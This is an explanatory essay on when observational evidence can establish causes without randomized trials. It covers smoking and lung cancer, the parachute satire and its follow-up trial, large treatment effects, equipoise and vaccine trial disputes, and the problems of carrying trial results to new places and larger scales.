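No trial ever randomly assigned people to smoke, and the case against cigarettes began with a case-control study, one of the lower-ranked designs in the evidence pyramid. In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported on 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals and 649 similar patients with other diseases. Only 2 of the men with lung cancer had never smoked, compared with 27 of the others. Smokers' odds of having lung cancer were therefore about 14 times those of men who had never smoked.

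Patients might misremember their habits, or doctors might have questioned the cancer patients differently. Doll and Hill therefore wrote to British doctors in 1951, asked how much they smoked, and waited. By 1956 they could report yearly deaths from lung cancer among men aged 35 and over:

| Tobacco per day | Deaths per 1,000 men per year |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| 1 to 14 grams | 0.47 |
| 15 to 24 grams | 0.86 |
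| 25 grams or more | 1.66 |

A man who smoked more than a pack a day (a cigarette contained about a gram of tobacco) had about 24 times the risk of a non-smoker.

#### Fisher's gene and Cornfield's arithmetic

R. A. Fisher, the statistician who had introduced randomization into experiments, was not convinced that smoking caused lung cancer. He suggested that a gene might make people both more inclined to smoke and more likely to develop the disease. There was some evidence that genes influenced smoking. In a set of German twins, 33 of 51 identical pairs had the same smoking habits, compared with 11 of 31 fraternal pairs. Fisher was a paid consultant to the tobacco manufacturers, but his objection about confounding was legitimate, and nobody could answer it with a randomized trial.

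In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered it with arithmetic. Suppose smoking is harmless, and a gene multiplies the risk of lung cancer by *k*. A proportion *p* of smokers carry the gene and a smaller proportion *q* of non-smokers do. Smokers will then appear to have a relative risk of

(1 + (*k* − 1)*p*) / (1 + (*k* − 1)*q*)

The apparent relative risk is always less than *p*/*q*, however large *k* is. If 50% of smokers (*p*) and 10% of non-smokers (*q*) carry a gene that multiplies the risk by 20 (*k*), the apparent relative risk is 10.5 divided by 2.9, or 3.6. If the gene multiplies the risk by 1,000, the apparent relative risk is still just under 5.

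To produce a ninefold difference, the gene would have to be more than nine times as common in smokers as in non-smokers. If 10% of non-smokers had it, more than 90% of smokers would have to have it. For the heaviest smokers in Doll and Hill's study, the gene would have to be about 24 times as common. No known trait was so strongly associated with smoking. In 2008 geneticists found a variant linked to both heavier smoking and lung cancer, but it raised the odds of the disease by only about 30%.

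The same arithmetic shows why weaker associations are much less secure. The observational studies of combined hormones had found a relative risk of heart disease of 0.66. A risk factor with a strong enough effect could have produced that result even if it was only slightly more than 1.5 times as common among women who did not take hormones as among women who did.

#### Hill's nine viewpoints

Cornfield's argument rules out only weak confounders, so a causal conclusion needs more support. In his 1965 lecture, Hill listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. He also discussed how much evidence different decisions require.

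| Viewpoint | What to ask | Smoking and lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How large is the association? | Nine- to tenfold, and more in heavy smokers |
| Consistency | Do different studies find it? | 29 retrospective and 7 prospective studies had done so |
| Specificity | Is the exposure linked to one disease in particular? | Only partly, since smokers die more often of many diseases |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | The British doctors reported their smoking years before they died |
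| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more disease? | Yes, at each step in the table above |
| Plausibility | Is there a believable mechanism? | Smoke contains substances that cause cancer in animals |
| Coherence | Does it fit what else is known? | Lung cancer became common after cigarettes did |
| Experiment | Does removing the exposure help? | People who quit have a lower risk than those who continue |
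| Analogy | Do similar causes have similar effects? | Soot causes cancer in chimney sweeps |

Textbooks often present these as criteria to check off, but Hill warned that none of them could prove a cause and that none was indispensable. Smoking does poorly on specificity, for example, and the conclusion survives. (A cause does have to precede its effect, so most epidemiologists treat temporality as an exception.)

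Researchers could later strengthen the evidence in the row on experiments, because they are allowed to assign smokers to get help with quitting, though not to assign people to smoke. The American Lung Health Study did this with 5,887 smokers, and after about 14 years fewer had died in the group offered help. By then, governments had been acting on the observational evidence for decades.

#### The demand for proof

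Cigarette companies exploited the lack of an experiment on smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 American newspapers. They claimed there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes" of lung cancer, questioned the statistics, and promised to pay for research. For decades afterwards, industry spokesmen repeated that statistics could not establish a cause and that scientists needed to know more. The words "Doubt is our product" appear in an internal memo about this strategy, written at the company Brown & Williamson in 1969.

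The argument was effective partly because it started from a true claim, that an association alone does not prove a cause. But the companies treated each remaining uncertainty as a reason to wait. Nobody could ethically run the experiment that would have settled the matter, so a government that accepted this standard would never have acted.

The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer in men. The next year Congress required a warning on cigarette packs, but only that smoking "may be hazardous", and the same law barred regulators for several years from requiring warnings in advertisements. Cigarette commercials stayed on American television until January 1971. It is hard to measure how much of the delay was due to manufactured doubt, since tobacco companies also had powerful friends in Congress and tens of millions of addicted customers. In 2006 a federal court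 ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking.

Hill concluded in a 1965 lecture that all scientific work is incomplete, but that this does not give anyone "a freedom to ignore the knowledge we already have".

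## The parachute argument and effects too large to need a trial

A trial of smoking would have been unethical, but some other questions lack trials because the answer seems too obvious to need one. The standard example, the parachute, comes from a joke in the *British Medical Journal*.

In 2003, Smith and Pell published *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma related to gravitational challenge*, a satirical systematic review of randomized trials of parachutes. They searched the usual medical databases for trials involving jumps from more than 100 meters and found none. They then raised the standard objections to observational evidence. A few people have survived enormous falls without a parachute, and some have died using one. People who jump from aircraft without a parachute probably have more psychiatric illness than those who jump with one, so confounding might explain the apparent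 benefit. Smith and Pell proposed that the most radical advocates of evidence-based medicine volunteer for a crossover trial, in which each would jump once with a parachute and once with a placebo.

The serious version of the parachute argument is that if nobody may use a treatment until it has passed a randomized trial, then nobody may use a parachute, which is absurd, so the rule must be wrong.

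The parachute argument is valid against the rule that every treatment needs a randomized trial, but few people held that rule. The Canadian Task Force and Sackett's group had both allowed for exceptions. Smith and Pell also acknowledged that observational studies had misled doctors about hormone therapy after menopause. They suggested using "common sense" to recognize an exception, but people had also thought it common sense that Scared Straight would work.

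### A trial with parachutes

Fifteen years later, a team of doctors ran the trial and published it as *Parachute use to prevent death and major trauma when jumping from aircraft* (Yeh, Valsdottir and colleagues, 2018). They approached 92 aircraft passengers, and 23 agreed to take part. Twelve jumped with a parachute and 11 with an empty backpack, according to Scientific American's *Volunteers Jumped with or without a Parachute to Gauge Its Effectiveness*. Nobody in either group died or suffered a major injury, so the trial found no difference between them.

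The aircraft were parked, and the average jump was 0.6 meters. The 69 passengers who did not enroll had been flying at an average of 9,146 meters and 800 kilometers an hour.

Yeh and colleagues use the joke to warn that when people already believe in a treatment, a trial may enroll mainly those it seems least likely to help. The invented drug discussed earlier saves severe cases but does nothing for mild ones. Doctors who are sure that it works may refuse to randomize their severe patients. The trial would then contain only mild cases and would find no effect.

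Some specialists have made this argument about stents, small tubes that hold open a narrowed artery to the kidney. When trials found no benefit, the specialists replied that doctors had kept the patients who most needed a stent out of the trials. But people could give the same reply after any disappointing trial. Powell and Prasad (2022), in *Where are randomized trials necessary*, answer that selective enrollment is a flaw in how people run trials, not in randomizing, and that a flawed negative trial still leaves the benefit unproven. Trialists can at least reveal selective enrollment by reporting how the people who enrolled differed from those who did not, as the parachute paper does.

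### Medical practices that people have called parachutes

Doctors have often cited the 2003 joke in defense of real treatments. In 2018 Michael Hayes and colleagues reviewed 822 articles that cited it and found 35 that compared a particular medical practice to a parachute. Xu and Prasad, in *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine*, did the same for 413 citations of either parachute paper between 2016 and 2020 and found 21. Both teams then looked for randomized trials of those practices.

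| | Hayes and colleagues | Xu and Prasad |
|---|---|---|
| Practices compared to a parachute | 35 | 21 |
| Trials supported the practice | 6 | 5 |
| Trials contradicted it | 5 | 7 |
| Trials gave mixed results | 5 | 2 |
| Trials halted or still running | 6 | not counted |
| No trial found | 13 | 7 |

Trials supported the use of treatments likened to parachutes in 11 cases and contradicted it in 12. Even the most effective treatment helped only 31 more patients in every 100 in the first study and 44 in the second, while a parachute saves more than 99 in every 100 people who fall from a great height.

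These counts are weak evidence of how many real parachutes medicine has. People make the comparison when somebody has questioned a practice, so the counts tend to miss undisputed treatments such as insulin for diabetes. The 13 untested practices in the first study include mechanical ventilation for acute lung injury and surgery for sudden bleeding between the skull and the brain, which may well be real parachutes. Some of the matches between claims and trials are also loose. One article had called it common sense to scan critically ill patients. Xu and Prasad counted this as refuted by a trial that compared immediate whole-body CT scans with conventional imaging and selective scans, but the patients in both groups had imaging.

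The studies do show that a doctor's conviction that a treatment is like a parachute is poor evidence that the treatment works. Vinay Prasad, who also worked on the surveys of medical reversals, co-wrote both studies.

### Measuring an effect against the natural course

A better test of when observations are enough without a randomised trial came from within the evidence-based movement. In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (Glasziou et al., 2007), Iain Chalmers, who had opened the Cochrane Centre, and three co-authors proposed comparing the effect of a treatment, the "signal", with what would have happened without it, the "noise".

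One of their examples is a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. In a technique called the mother's kiss, the mother blocks the clear nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead pops out. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The bead has been stuck for two hours, which is 720 periods of ten seconds, and has not moved.
2. A removal rate of zero would make the ratio infinite, so they count half a removal. The rate without treatment is then 0.5/720 per period.
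3. With the kiss, the bead comes out within one period, a rate of 1.
4. Dividing 1 by 0.5/720 gives a rate ratio of 1,440.

In the "mother's kiss", a mother blows into her child's mouth to dislodge an object, such as a bead, from the child's nose. If the technique had no effect, the bead would have had to come loose by itself during the ten seconds when she blew.

A single success does not show how often the kiss works, because doctors tend to report successes and forget failures. In one series, it worked for 15 of 19 children. *Of parachutes, nasal peas, and RCTs* (Glasziou, 2013) describes a later review in which every single-patient report was a success, but the kiss worked only a little more than half the time in case series. Even if it works half the time, the rate ratio is 720.

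Glasziou and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a trial is unnecessary when the difference has a less than 1% probability of arising by chance alone and the rate ratio is above 10. The ratio threshold is stricter than GRADE's thresholds for large effects and rests partly on simulations in which confounding had to be implausibly strong to produce ratios beyond 5 to 10. The observational results on hormones and heart disease, with a relative risk of about 0.66, fall far short of this threshold, while the 24-fold risk of lung cancer in the heaviest smokers is well above it.

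The method depends on knowing what would happen without treatment, and the untreated course varies greatly between conditions. A birthmark called a port-wine stain stays much the same after childhood, a cataract gets worse, a cold clears up, depression comes and goes, and a stroke may never happen. If a port-wine stain has not changed in ten years and fades within three months of laser treatment, the rates are one improvement in 3 months with treatment and half an improvement in 120 months without it, a ratio of 80. Depression that lifts within three months of starting a drug might have lifted anyway.

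Ratios can mislead, though, because they depend on which outcome one counts. Glasziou supposes that 1 person in 10,000 survives a long fall without a parachute, and that an imperfect parachute saves 9 in 10. Survival is then 9,000 times as likely with the parachute, but the risk of death falls from 99.99% to 10%, a ratio of just under 10. The percentages matter too, because a large ratio can reflect a small difference. If a drug appears to raise survival from 0.1% to 1.1%, the ratio is 11, but that is one extra survivor per 100 patients, and a single misdiagnosed patient could account for it.

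An obvious effect also doesn't show which of two effective treatments is better. Surgeons can treat severe heartburn by wrapping the top of the stomach around the gullet. In one series, 95% of patients had abnormal test results before this operation and 5% afterwards. That is enough to conclude that the operation works, but finding out whether it works better than drugs still takes a trial.

### Why most very large effects shrink

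An effect can also look enormous by chance, even in a randomized trial. Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012), in *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, searched the Cochrane database for trials with a statistically significant odds ratio of at least 5. Of 85,002 comparisons from 3,082 reviews, 9.7% had such an effect in the first published trial, and another 6.1% had one only in a later trial. They then studied random samples of both groups to see what happened to the effect when other trials were included.

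| | Very large effect in the first trial | Very large effect only in a later trial |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of events, such as deaths, in the trial | 18 | 15 |
| Median odds ratio in the trial | 11.88 | 10.02 |
| Median odds ratio with other trials included | 4.20 | 2.60 |
| Share of effects that became smaller | 90% | 98% |

The small numbers of events explain much of the shrinkage. Suppose a trial has 20 patients in each group and 10 die in the control group. For the result to reach conventional statistical significance, no more than 3 may die in the treated group, which gives an odds ratio of at least 5.7. A moderate benefit can therefore reach significance only if the trial overestimates it. If a drug truly cuts mortality from 50% to 30%, an odds ratio of 2.3, 3 or fewer treated patients would die in about one trial in nine. Those trials would greatly exaggerate the drug's benefit,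 and later trials would show a smaller one.

Of the 500 sampled comparisons, 46 kept a very large and highly significant effect when the other trials were included, but none of these concerned deaths. In the whole database, the only treatment with a large and well-supported benefit for survival was extracorporeal oxygenation for newborns whose lungs are failing. A machine outside the body adds oxygen to the baby's blood.

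Powell and Prasad cite this as one treatment among 80,000 medical practices. That overstates how rare such treatments are, because the 85,002 comparisons came to about 28 per review, and one treatment can appear in many of them. The database also consists of trials, so it leaves out most treatments whose effects were so obvious that nobody ran one. *Empirical Evaluation* is better evidence about how to interpret a very large effect in an early trial than about how many treatments have effects too large to need a trial.

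### Equipoise

If a treatment seems almost certain to help, a trial that withholds it from half the patients may be unethical. Researchers therefore ask whether there is equipoise, meaning genuine uncertainty about which treatment is better. An individual doctor nearly always has a hunch, so requiring every doctor to be undecided would rule out most trials. In 1987 the ethicist Benjamin Freedman proposed requiring uncertainty among experts as a group instead. A doctor who favors one treatment can then enroll patients as long as informed colleagues disagree.

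Experts can still agree and be wrong, as many cardiologists were about encainide and flecainide. Powell and Prasad infer from such reversals that doctors can randomize almost everything in medicine, because equipoise usually exists. They add that many people once predicted that nobody would ever compare surgery with antibiotics for appendicitis, but researchers have since done so at least four times.

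Past mistakes are a reason to doubt a new drug supported by little more than a plausible mechanism, but not a reason to doubt insulin. Equipoise can also exist for one outcome and not for another, which caused much of the trouble in a recent dispute over vaccines.

### Placebos and vaccines

In spring 2025 the US health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that all new vaccines would need placebo-controlled safety trials before licensing. Placebos are seldom controversial when a disease has no vaccine yet. When a vaccine already exists, researchers have usually compared the new one with it, because a placebo would leave some participants unprotected. Supporters of placebos reply that comparing two vaccines can miss a side effect they share.

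A narrower dispute concerned covid-19 boosters. In May 2025 Prasad, the FDA's new head of vaccines, and Marty Makary, its commissioner, said the agency would want randomized trials before approving further boosters for healthy people under 65. They argued that nobody knew how much another dose helped people who already had some immunity. Critics objected that the virus changes faster than researchers can complete such trials, and that healthy people who wanted a booster would have trouble getting one in the meantime. That August the FDA limited its approvals of the updated vaccines to people aged 65 and over and younger people with a condition that put them at higher risk. Equipoise is easier to defend here than for a first measles vaccination, because the size of the remaining benefit was uncertain.

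#### The hepatitis B trial in Guinea-Bissau

The sharpest conflict arose over a planned hepatitis B vaccine trial in Guinea-Bissau, in West Africa. The WHO recommends vaccinating babies against hepatitis B at birth, but Guinea-Bissau starts at six weeks and had planned to add a birth dose in 2028. The Bandim Health Project, a research group linked to the University of Southern Denmark, wanted to randomize 14,000 newborns before then. Half would get their first dose at birth and half at six weeks, according to NOTUS's *Guinea-Bissau Suspends U.S.-Backed Hepatitis B Vaccine Trial Pending Review*. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention awarded $1.6 million for the study in December 2025.

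The researchers wanted to know how a dose of the hepatitis B vaccine at birth affects health in general, not whether it prevents hepatitis B. Earlier studies in Guinea-Bissau and The Gambia had raised the possibility of higher mortality. The researchers also pointed out that babies in the country were not routinely getting the dose, so by their reasoning the trial would take nothing away from the control group.

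The WHO's representative in Guinea-Bissau, Walter Kazadi Mulombo, called it unethical to withhold a hepatitis B vaccine that has been used for more than 30 years in over 115 countries, according to Graphic Online's *Why a US-funded vaccine trial on babies was cancelled in Guinea-Bissau* (2026). Nearly a fifth of the population has hepatitis B, and babies can catch it from their mothers during birth. If mothers are infected at that rate, up to about 1,400 of the 7,000 babies in the control group would have been born to infected mothers. Not all of those babies would catch the virus, but infection in infancy often becomes chronic, and chronic infection kills up to a quarter of those who have it. The Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention accused the researchers of exploiting a vaccine shortage to find people to study, according to BMJ Group's *Controversial African vaccine trial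 likened to Tuskegee is “cancelled”*.

One side compared the control group with the country's current practice, under which the trial withheld nothing. The other compared it with the care the researchers could have given every baby in the study, and by that standard the trial withheld a dose known to protect against a common and deadly infection. There might have been equipoise about overall mortality, but not about hepatitis B, and the evidence in earlier studies of a possible harm would have to be fairly convincing to justify that known risk.

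In January 2026 the health minister, Quinhin Nantote, suspended the trial pending review (Michigan Public, 2026), and the Danish university later placed it on hold. The researchers' revised plan, Bandim Health Project's *HBV-NSE trial protocol* (2026), adds a placebo and tests mothers for hepatitis B, which would identify many of the babies at highest risk. Guinea-Bissau's ethics committee approved the new version in July, and the university approved it in October. But Nantote said that month that the suspension still stood, and by early November the lead researcher had confirmed that the trial would not go ahead (EconoTimes, 2026). Graphic Online reports that officials may now introduce the birth dose in the first quarter of 2027, which would end the researchers' chance to run the trial.

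### What an obvious effect requires

To recognize a treatment's effect without a comparison group, doctors need to know what usually happens without the treatment, see the outcome soon after giving it, and observe this repeatedly. Watching a vaccinated baby can't show whether the hepatitis B vaccine worked, because most babies would have escaped infection without it and liver cancer takes decades to appear. Confidence in the vaccine therefore has to come from comparing groups of people.

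Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which a device sends electrical pulses into the brain, provides all three. The tremor does not normally go away by itself, so the baseline is known. It subsides when someone switches the device on and returns when they switch it off, and they can repeat the test as often as they like.

The cancer drug dostarlimab is a harder case. *A novel trial methodology to test interventions with very large effect sizes* describes a study without a control group in which all of the first 12 patients with a particular genetic type of rectal cancer had a complete response, meaning that doctors could no longer find any tumor. If the drug's true success rate were below about 74%, 12 successes in a row would happen less than 2.5% of the time. These tumors hardly ever disappear without treatment, so no control group is needed to conclude that dostarlimab makes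 them disappear. But the patients also went without the usual chemoradiotherapy and surgery, and their doctors could not tell from 12 complete responses whether these patients would live as long as those who had the usual treatment.

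## Carrying a trial result to a new place or a larger scale

A study reports on particular people at a particular time, whether they are a dozen cancer patients or several thousand families on welfare. The government that reads it usually wants to know about other people, in another place and in much larger numbers. Cartwright's distinction between "it works somewhere" and "it will work for us" concerns this step, and the argument a policymaker needs runs roughly as follows:

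1. The program helped to produce the outcome there.
2. It can play the same causal role here.
3. Whatever else it needs in order to work is present here, for at least some people.
4. So it will help at least some people here.

A good trial can establish the first premise, but it doesn't address the second or third. A program also needs other things in order to work, which Cartwright calls support factors. A match, for example, lights a fire only if there is oxygen and something dry to burn. Researchers who ran a trial of matches in a barn full of dry straw would find them very effective, and might not think to record the oxygen or the straw.

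### Child nutrition in Tamil Nadu and Bangladesh

Cartwright (2012), in *Will This Policy Work for You?*, compares two nutrition projects that the World Bank funded. The one in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, combined extra food for children, health care, and lessons for mothers on feeding a child well with little money. It covered rural areas with about 9 million people, in the districts with the worst nutrition. Malnutrition fell, and the Bank's evaluators credited half to three-quarters of the fall to this project and other nutrition programs in the same areas.

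The Bank then used the project as a model for Bangladesh, starting in 1995. *Warranting the use of causal claims* (2012) quotes a description of this as a "blueprint approach" that made little effort to adapt the design. Six years later, Save the Children UK found malnutrition just as common in the project areas as outside them. The lessons had partly succeeded, since caregivers in the project areas generally knew more about looking after children.

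One explanation is that families treated the project's food as a replacement, so a child who ate at the feeding center got less at home and someone else in the family ate the food this saved. Another explanation is that the project taught the wrong people. Men do the shopping in rural Bangladesh, and where a young mother lives with her mother-in-law, the older woman runs the women's side of the household. In the more conservative areas, these young mothers were also less likely to take part.

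Cartwright concludes that the project worked in India because extra food reached the child and advice reached whoever decided what the child ate. "Food plus lessons for mothers" was a poor description of this cause. The project's food and lessons did both things in Tamil Nadu, but in Bangladesh they often did neither. Copying a program exactly may therefore not reproduce what made it work.

This diagnosis came after the failure, and nobody has tested it by running a corrected version of the project. Neither project was a randomized trial, so the Indian success may also be less certain than it looked. But Howard White, an evaluation specialist, learned about the role of mothers-in-law from existing work by anthropologists, which suggests that planners could have found the problem before they spent the money.

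### Smaller classes in Tennessee and California

The first premise had much stronger support in the case of class size. Starting in 1985, Tennessee ran a randomized trial with about 11,600 pupils in kindergarten through third grade, in some 80 schools. Pupils in classes of 13 to 17 scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on tests than those in classes of 22 to 25. That gain would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 58th.

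In 1996 California offered its schools extra money for every class of 20 or fewer in the same grades. Within a few years nearly all of them had accepted, and average class size had fallen from almost 30 to about 20. The program cost more than a billion dollars a year. Schools had to find thousands of teachers at once. The share of teachers in these grades without full credentials rose from about 2% to more than 12% in two years, and some schools turned libraries and music rooms into classrooms.

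Test scores rose, but the state's evaluators could not connect the rise to smaller classes. The economists Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin later estimated that smaller classes did help, other things being equal, but that less experienced and less qualified teachers canceled some of the gain, and in some schools all of it. Their estimate is observational, and because almost every school had joined, few were left for comparison.

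Tennessee's trial of small classes needed a modest number of extra teachers and rooms. A supply of good teachers was a support factor in Tennessee, and California used up its own supply by applying the policy everywhere at once. A California class of 20 was also closer in size to Tennessee's ordinary classes than to its small ones, so the two states tested different things.

### A formula for moving an effect

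Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, tried to state the conditions under which researchers may carry a result from one population to another, which they call transportability. Listing what might go wrong is easy, and they remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private".

Their simplest case needs only a weighted average. Suppose a trial finds that a tutoring program adds 10 points to the test scores of poor pupils and 2 points to those of other pupils. In the district that ran the trial, 80% of pupils are poor, and the average effect is

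0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points.

A second district has only 20% poor pupils. If the program does the same for each kind of pupil there, its average effect will be

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points.

Pearl and Bareinboim write the calculation as

P\*(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | do(*x*), *z*) P\*(*z*), summed over *z*.

Here *x* is the treatment, *y* the outcome and *z* the group, such as poor pupils. "Do" means somebody sets the treatment, as in a trial, instead of observing who chose it. The asterisk marks the new population. The formula combines the trial results for each group with the size of that group in the new place.

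The result depends on choosing the right *z*. Say the researchers recorded free school meals instead of poverty. In the first district, all the poor pupils and no others get free meals, so the trial still shows gains of 10 and 2 points. The second district gives free meals to 60% of its pupils, though only 20% are poor. Weighting by meals then predicts 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 points, nearly twice the true figure. Pearl and Bareinboim give a similar example, in which language skills stand in for age in Los Angeles and New York. They show that whether to reweight depends on *why* the two cities differ, which researchers cannot learn from the data on language skills alone.

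The formula also changes if the treatment affects *z*, as hormones affect cholesterol. It should then weight each level of *z* by the share of people in the new population who would have that level under treatment, not the share who have it now.

Pearl and Bareinboim use diagrams in which an extra arrow marks each process that may differ between two populations. A missing arrow means assuming that the process is the same in both, and someone has to defend that assumption with knowledge from outside the trial. Reweighting Tennessee's results by poverty could not have made California's policy work, because Tennessee had not randomly assigned classes to hastily hired teachers and so had no results for such classes to reweight.

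### What happens when programs move

Researchers in Kenya designed a trial to test whether an earlier result would hold in a new setting. Smaller trials had found that teachers hired on short contracts, outside the civil service, raised test scores cheaply, so the government planned to hire such teachers. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) describe the new trial in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*. They randomly divided 192 state primary schools into three equal groups. Schools in the first group could hire a contract teacher through the charity World Vision, those in the second could hire one through the education ministry, and those in the third got no extra teacher.

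Test scores rose by about 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, nearly as much as in Tennessee's small classes. The gain was indistinguishable from zero in the ministry's schools, which offered the same contracts. The charity and the ministry hired at similar rates, and measurable differences between their teachers explained little of the gap.

Bold and colleagues looked for the cause in politics and administration. In October 2010, before the pilot had finished, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers nationwide. The national teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them, and the ministry's teachers in the pilot may have stopped believing that their jobs depended on performance. The ministry also paid its teachers later and visited its schools less often, but only late pay was associated with smaller gains. These explanations are more tentative than the main result. A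 weakness of the main result is that pupils in the ministry's schools started with somewhat higher scores, so the estimate for those schools changes if the analysis ignores starting scores.

Some versions of the contract did much better. Scores rose by 0.4 standard deviations where teachers got higher pay and parents were trained to oversee them, although only 16 schools had that combination. The government did not use it in the national program.

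The gap between charities and governments also appears in a much larger collection of studies. The economist Eva Vivalt gathered 15,024 estimates from 635 papers on 20 kinds of development program, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed her. Vivalt (2019) counts 474 randomized evaluations among them. A typical new result differed by almost 100% from the average of earlier results for the same kind of program. Such a difference can matter less than it suggests, because many of these programs have small effects. If earlier studies average a gain of 0.05 standard deviations and the next finds 0.10, the difference is 100% but might not change anyone's decision. Some of the scatter is also due to chance. But Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, found that programs run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after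 allowing for sample size. Accounting for such features of a study appreciably reduced the unexplained variation.

#### Nudges in journals and in government

A nudge is a small change in how an organization presents a choice, such as a reworded letter or a text message reminder. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected all 126 trials that two of the largest American nudge units had run. The trials covered 23 million people, and DellaVigna and Linos compared them with nudge trials published in academic journals.

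| | Academic journals | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Average rise in take-up | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Rise relative to the control group | 33.4% | 8.0% |

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap, or roughly 5 of the 7.3 points, to selective publication, which small samples made worse. Journals had printed the trials that came out well, as they had with antidepressants, so most of the gap arose because published results overstated the effect of nudges in their original settings, not because nudges weakened when officials used them. Differences in the nudges themselves, such as letters in place of personal contact, account for most of the rest.

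An earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), reports that most forecasters expected the government nudges to work better than they did, while people who ran nudges professionally predicted the effect almost exactly. *Scaling Nudges* (2025) describes growing doubt in the field about whether nudges can produce meaningful change, and considers how much the results depend on people's prior motivation and on substitution effects.

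#### Criminal justice

Stevenson (2023), an economist and law professor, argues more broadly in *Cause, Effect, and the Structure of the Social World* that most criminal justice reforms show little lasting effect when researchers test them rigorously. Stevenson thinks this shows that people's circumstances tend to push them back onto their earlier path and that small interventions seldom set off large changes.

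Hawaii's HOPE program gave people on probation a short but certain jail stay for each violation. In the first trial, 21% of people in the program were arrested for a new crime within a year, compared with 47% of those on ordinary probation. But a later trial of the approach, with about 1,500 people in four mainland states, found no clear overall reduction in new arrests.

The journal Vital City published replies to Stevenson. One, *The Hubris of Social Scientists*, accepts the central claim and adds that trials in other social fields disappoint as often. Another, *The Case for Optimism*, agrees in part but argues that trials have made a big difference and that abandoning them would be dangerous. Stevenson's evidence concerns limited programs of the kind researchers can randomize, so it can't show that a much larger reform would fail. It also doesn't count against trials as a method, because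 without them people might still believe that most of these programs worked.

### Deaton and Cartwright's wider critique

The economist Angus Deaton had criticized the enthusiasm for trials in development aid for a decade before he and Cartwright combined their objections in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*. They argue that trials deserve no special status, though they do not oppose their use, and that the best method depends on the question and on what people already know.

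Some of their objections concern the trial itself. Any single trial may have chance imbalances, and the usual calculation of the margin of error can fail when a few people have very large responses. They simulate a treatment whose average effect is zero because a few large gains balance many small losses, as might happen with small business loans. With 25 people in each group, the standard test gives a false positive 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 500 in each group, the figure is 6%. This may matter in practice, since the economist Alwyn Young reanalyzed 53 papers on economic experiments and found that 30% to 40% of the individually significant effects were no longer significant under a more careful test.

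They also object to ignoring what people already know. Before any trial of extracorporeal oxygenation for newborns with failing lungs, the treatment's inventors had seen mortality fall from 80% to 20%. In a first trial, all 11 babies given oxygenation lived and the one given conventional treatment died. Doctors still thought a standard trial necessary, and 4 of the 10 babies in its control group died, compared with none of the 9 given oxygenation.

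Most of the critique concerns how people apply trial results. The RAND experiment found that families cut their medical spending by 0.1% to 0.2% for each 1% rise in their share of the bill. Analysts have treated that estimate as a constant ever since. J-PAL has ranked programs by the extra years of schooling each buys for $100, with deworming in Kenya at 11.91 years and cash payments in Mexico at 0.01. That ranking helps a donor choose between Kenya and Mexico, but it does not show that deworming would add more schooling than cash in a third country, where children may have few worms. The Kenyan study took place in Busia, which has some of the country's highest infection rates.

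#### Effects that appear only at scale

A program can also change the conditions that made it work. Deaton and Cartwright imagine a trial in which a new way of using fertilizer raises cocoa farmers' yields and incomes. If every cocoa farmer adopts it, the extra cocoa drives down the price. Suppose yields rise by 20% and the price falls by 30%. Each farmer's revenue then falls to 84% of what it was (1.2 × 0.7), so the policy leaves farmers poorer even though yields rise as they did in the trial. The hiring rush in California was a similar effect in the market for teachers.

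#### Which criticisms also apply to observational studies

Deaton and Cartwright acknowledge that the problems of simple extrapolation affect laboratory experiments and most observational findings as well. The Tamil Nadu evaluation is itself an example. Sorting their main objections by how far they single out trials gives roughly this picture:

| Objection | Observational studies |
|---|---|
| Support factors differ between places | Equally affected |
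| An average may not fit a particular person or school | Equally affected |
| A few extreme responses distort the statistics | Equally affected |
| Effects change when everyone gets the program | Equally affected, unless the program already runs at full scale |
| Participants and places are unusual, because they had to agree to a trial | Often less affected, since records may cover a whole population |
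| The program is temporary, or outsiders with money run it | Often less affected |
| The groups may differ in other ways | Usually worse affected, since the differences need not be due to chance |

Deaton and Cartwright think observational researchers have another advantage, because they are used to defending assumptions about how causes work, and applying a result elsewhere requires such assumptions. This advantage is a matter of habit, and a researcher with a trial can make the same assumptions while starting from a firmer estimate. On LaLonde's evidence, an observational estimate of job training's effect could have the wrong sign even before anyone applied it elsewhere.

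### Replies from the people who run trials

Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo, two of J-PAL's founders, accepted in 2009 that effects may vary from place to place. They argued that researchers could learn how an effect varies by running enough trials in varied enough places, but not by comparing observational studies, whose results may differ because of different confounding. This is right in principle, but the number of trials needed could be very large. If five yes-or-no conditions might matter, there are 32 combinations to cover.

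Banerjee and several co-authors have also defended randomizing as a means of persuasion. In Deaton and Cartwright's account of the argument, a researcher who only had to convince herself should choose the assignment she would learn the most from. For example, a school administrator who believes that family background matters and school quality doesn't could send deprived children to good schools and privileged children to bad ones. People with other beliefs would dismiss the result, but they would have less to object to if the children were assigned by lottery. Deaton and Cartwright reply that skeptics can still complain afterwards that the groups were unbalanced. They add that science cannot progress by setting aside existing knowledge.

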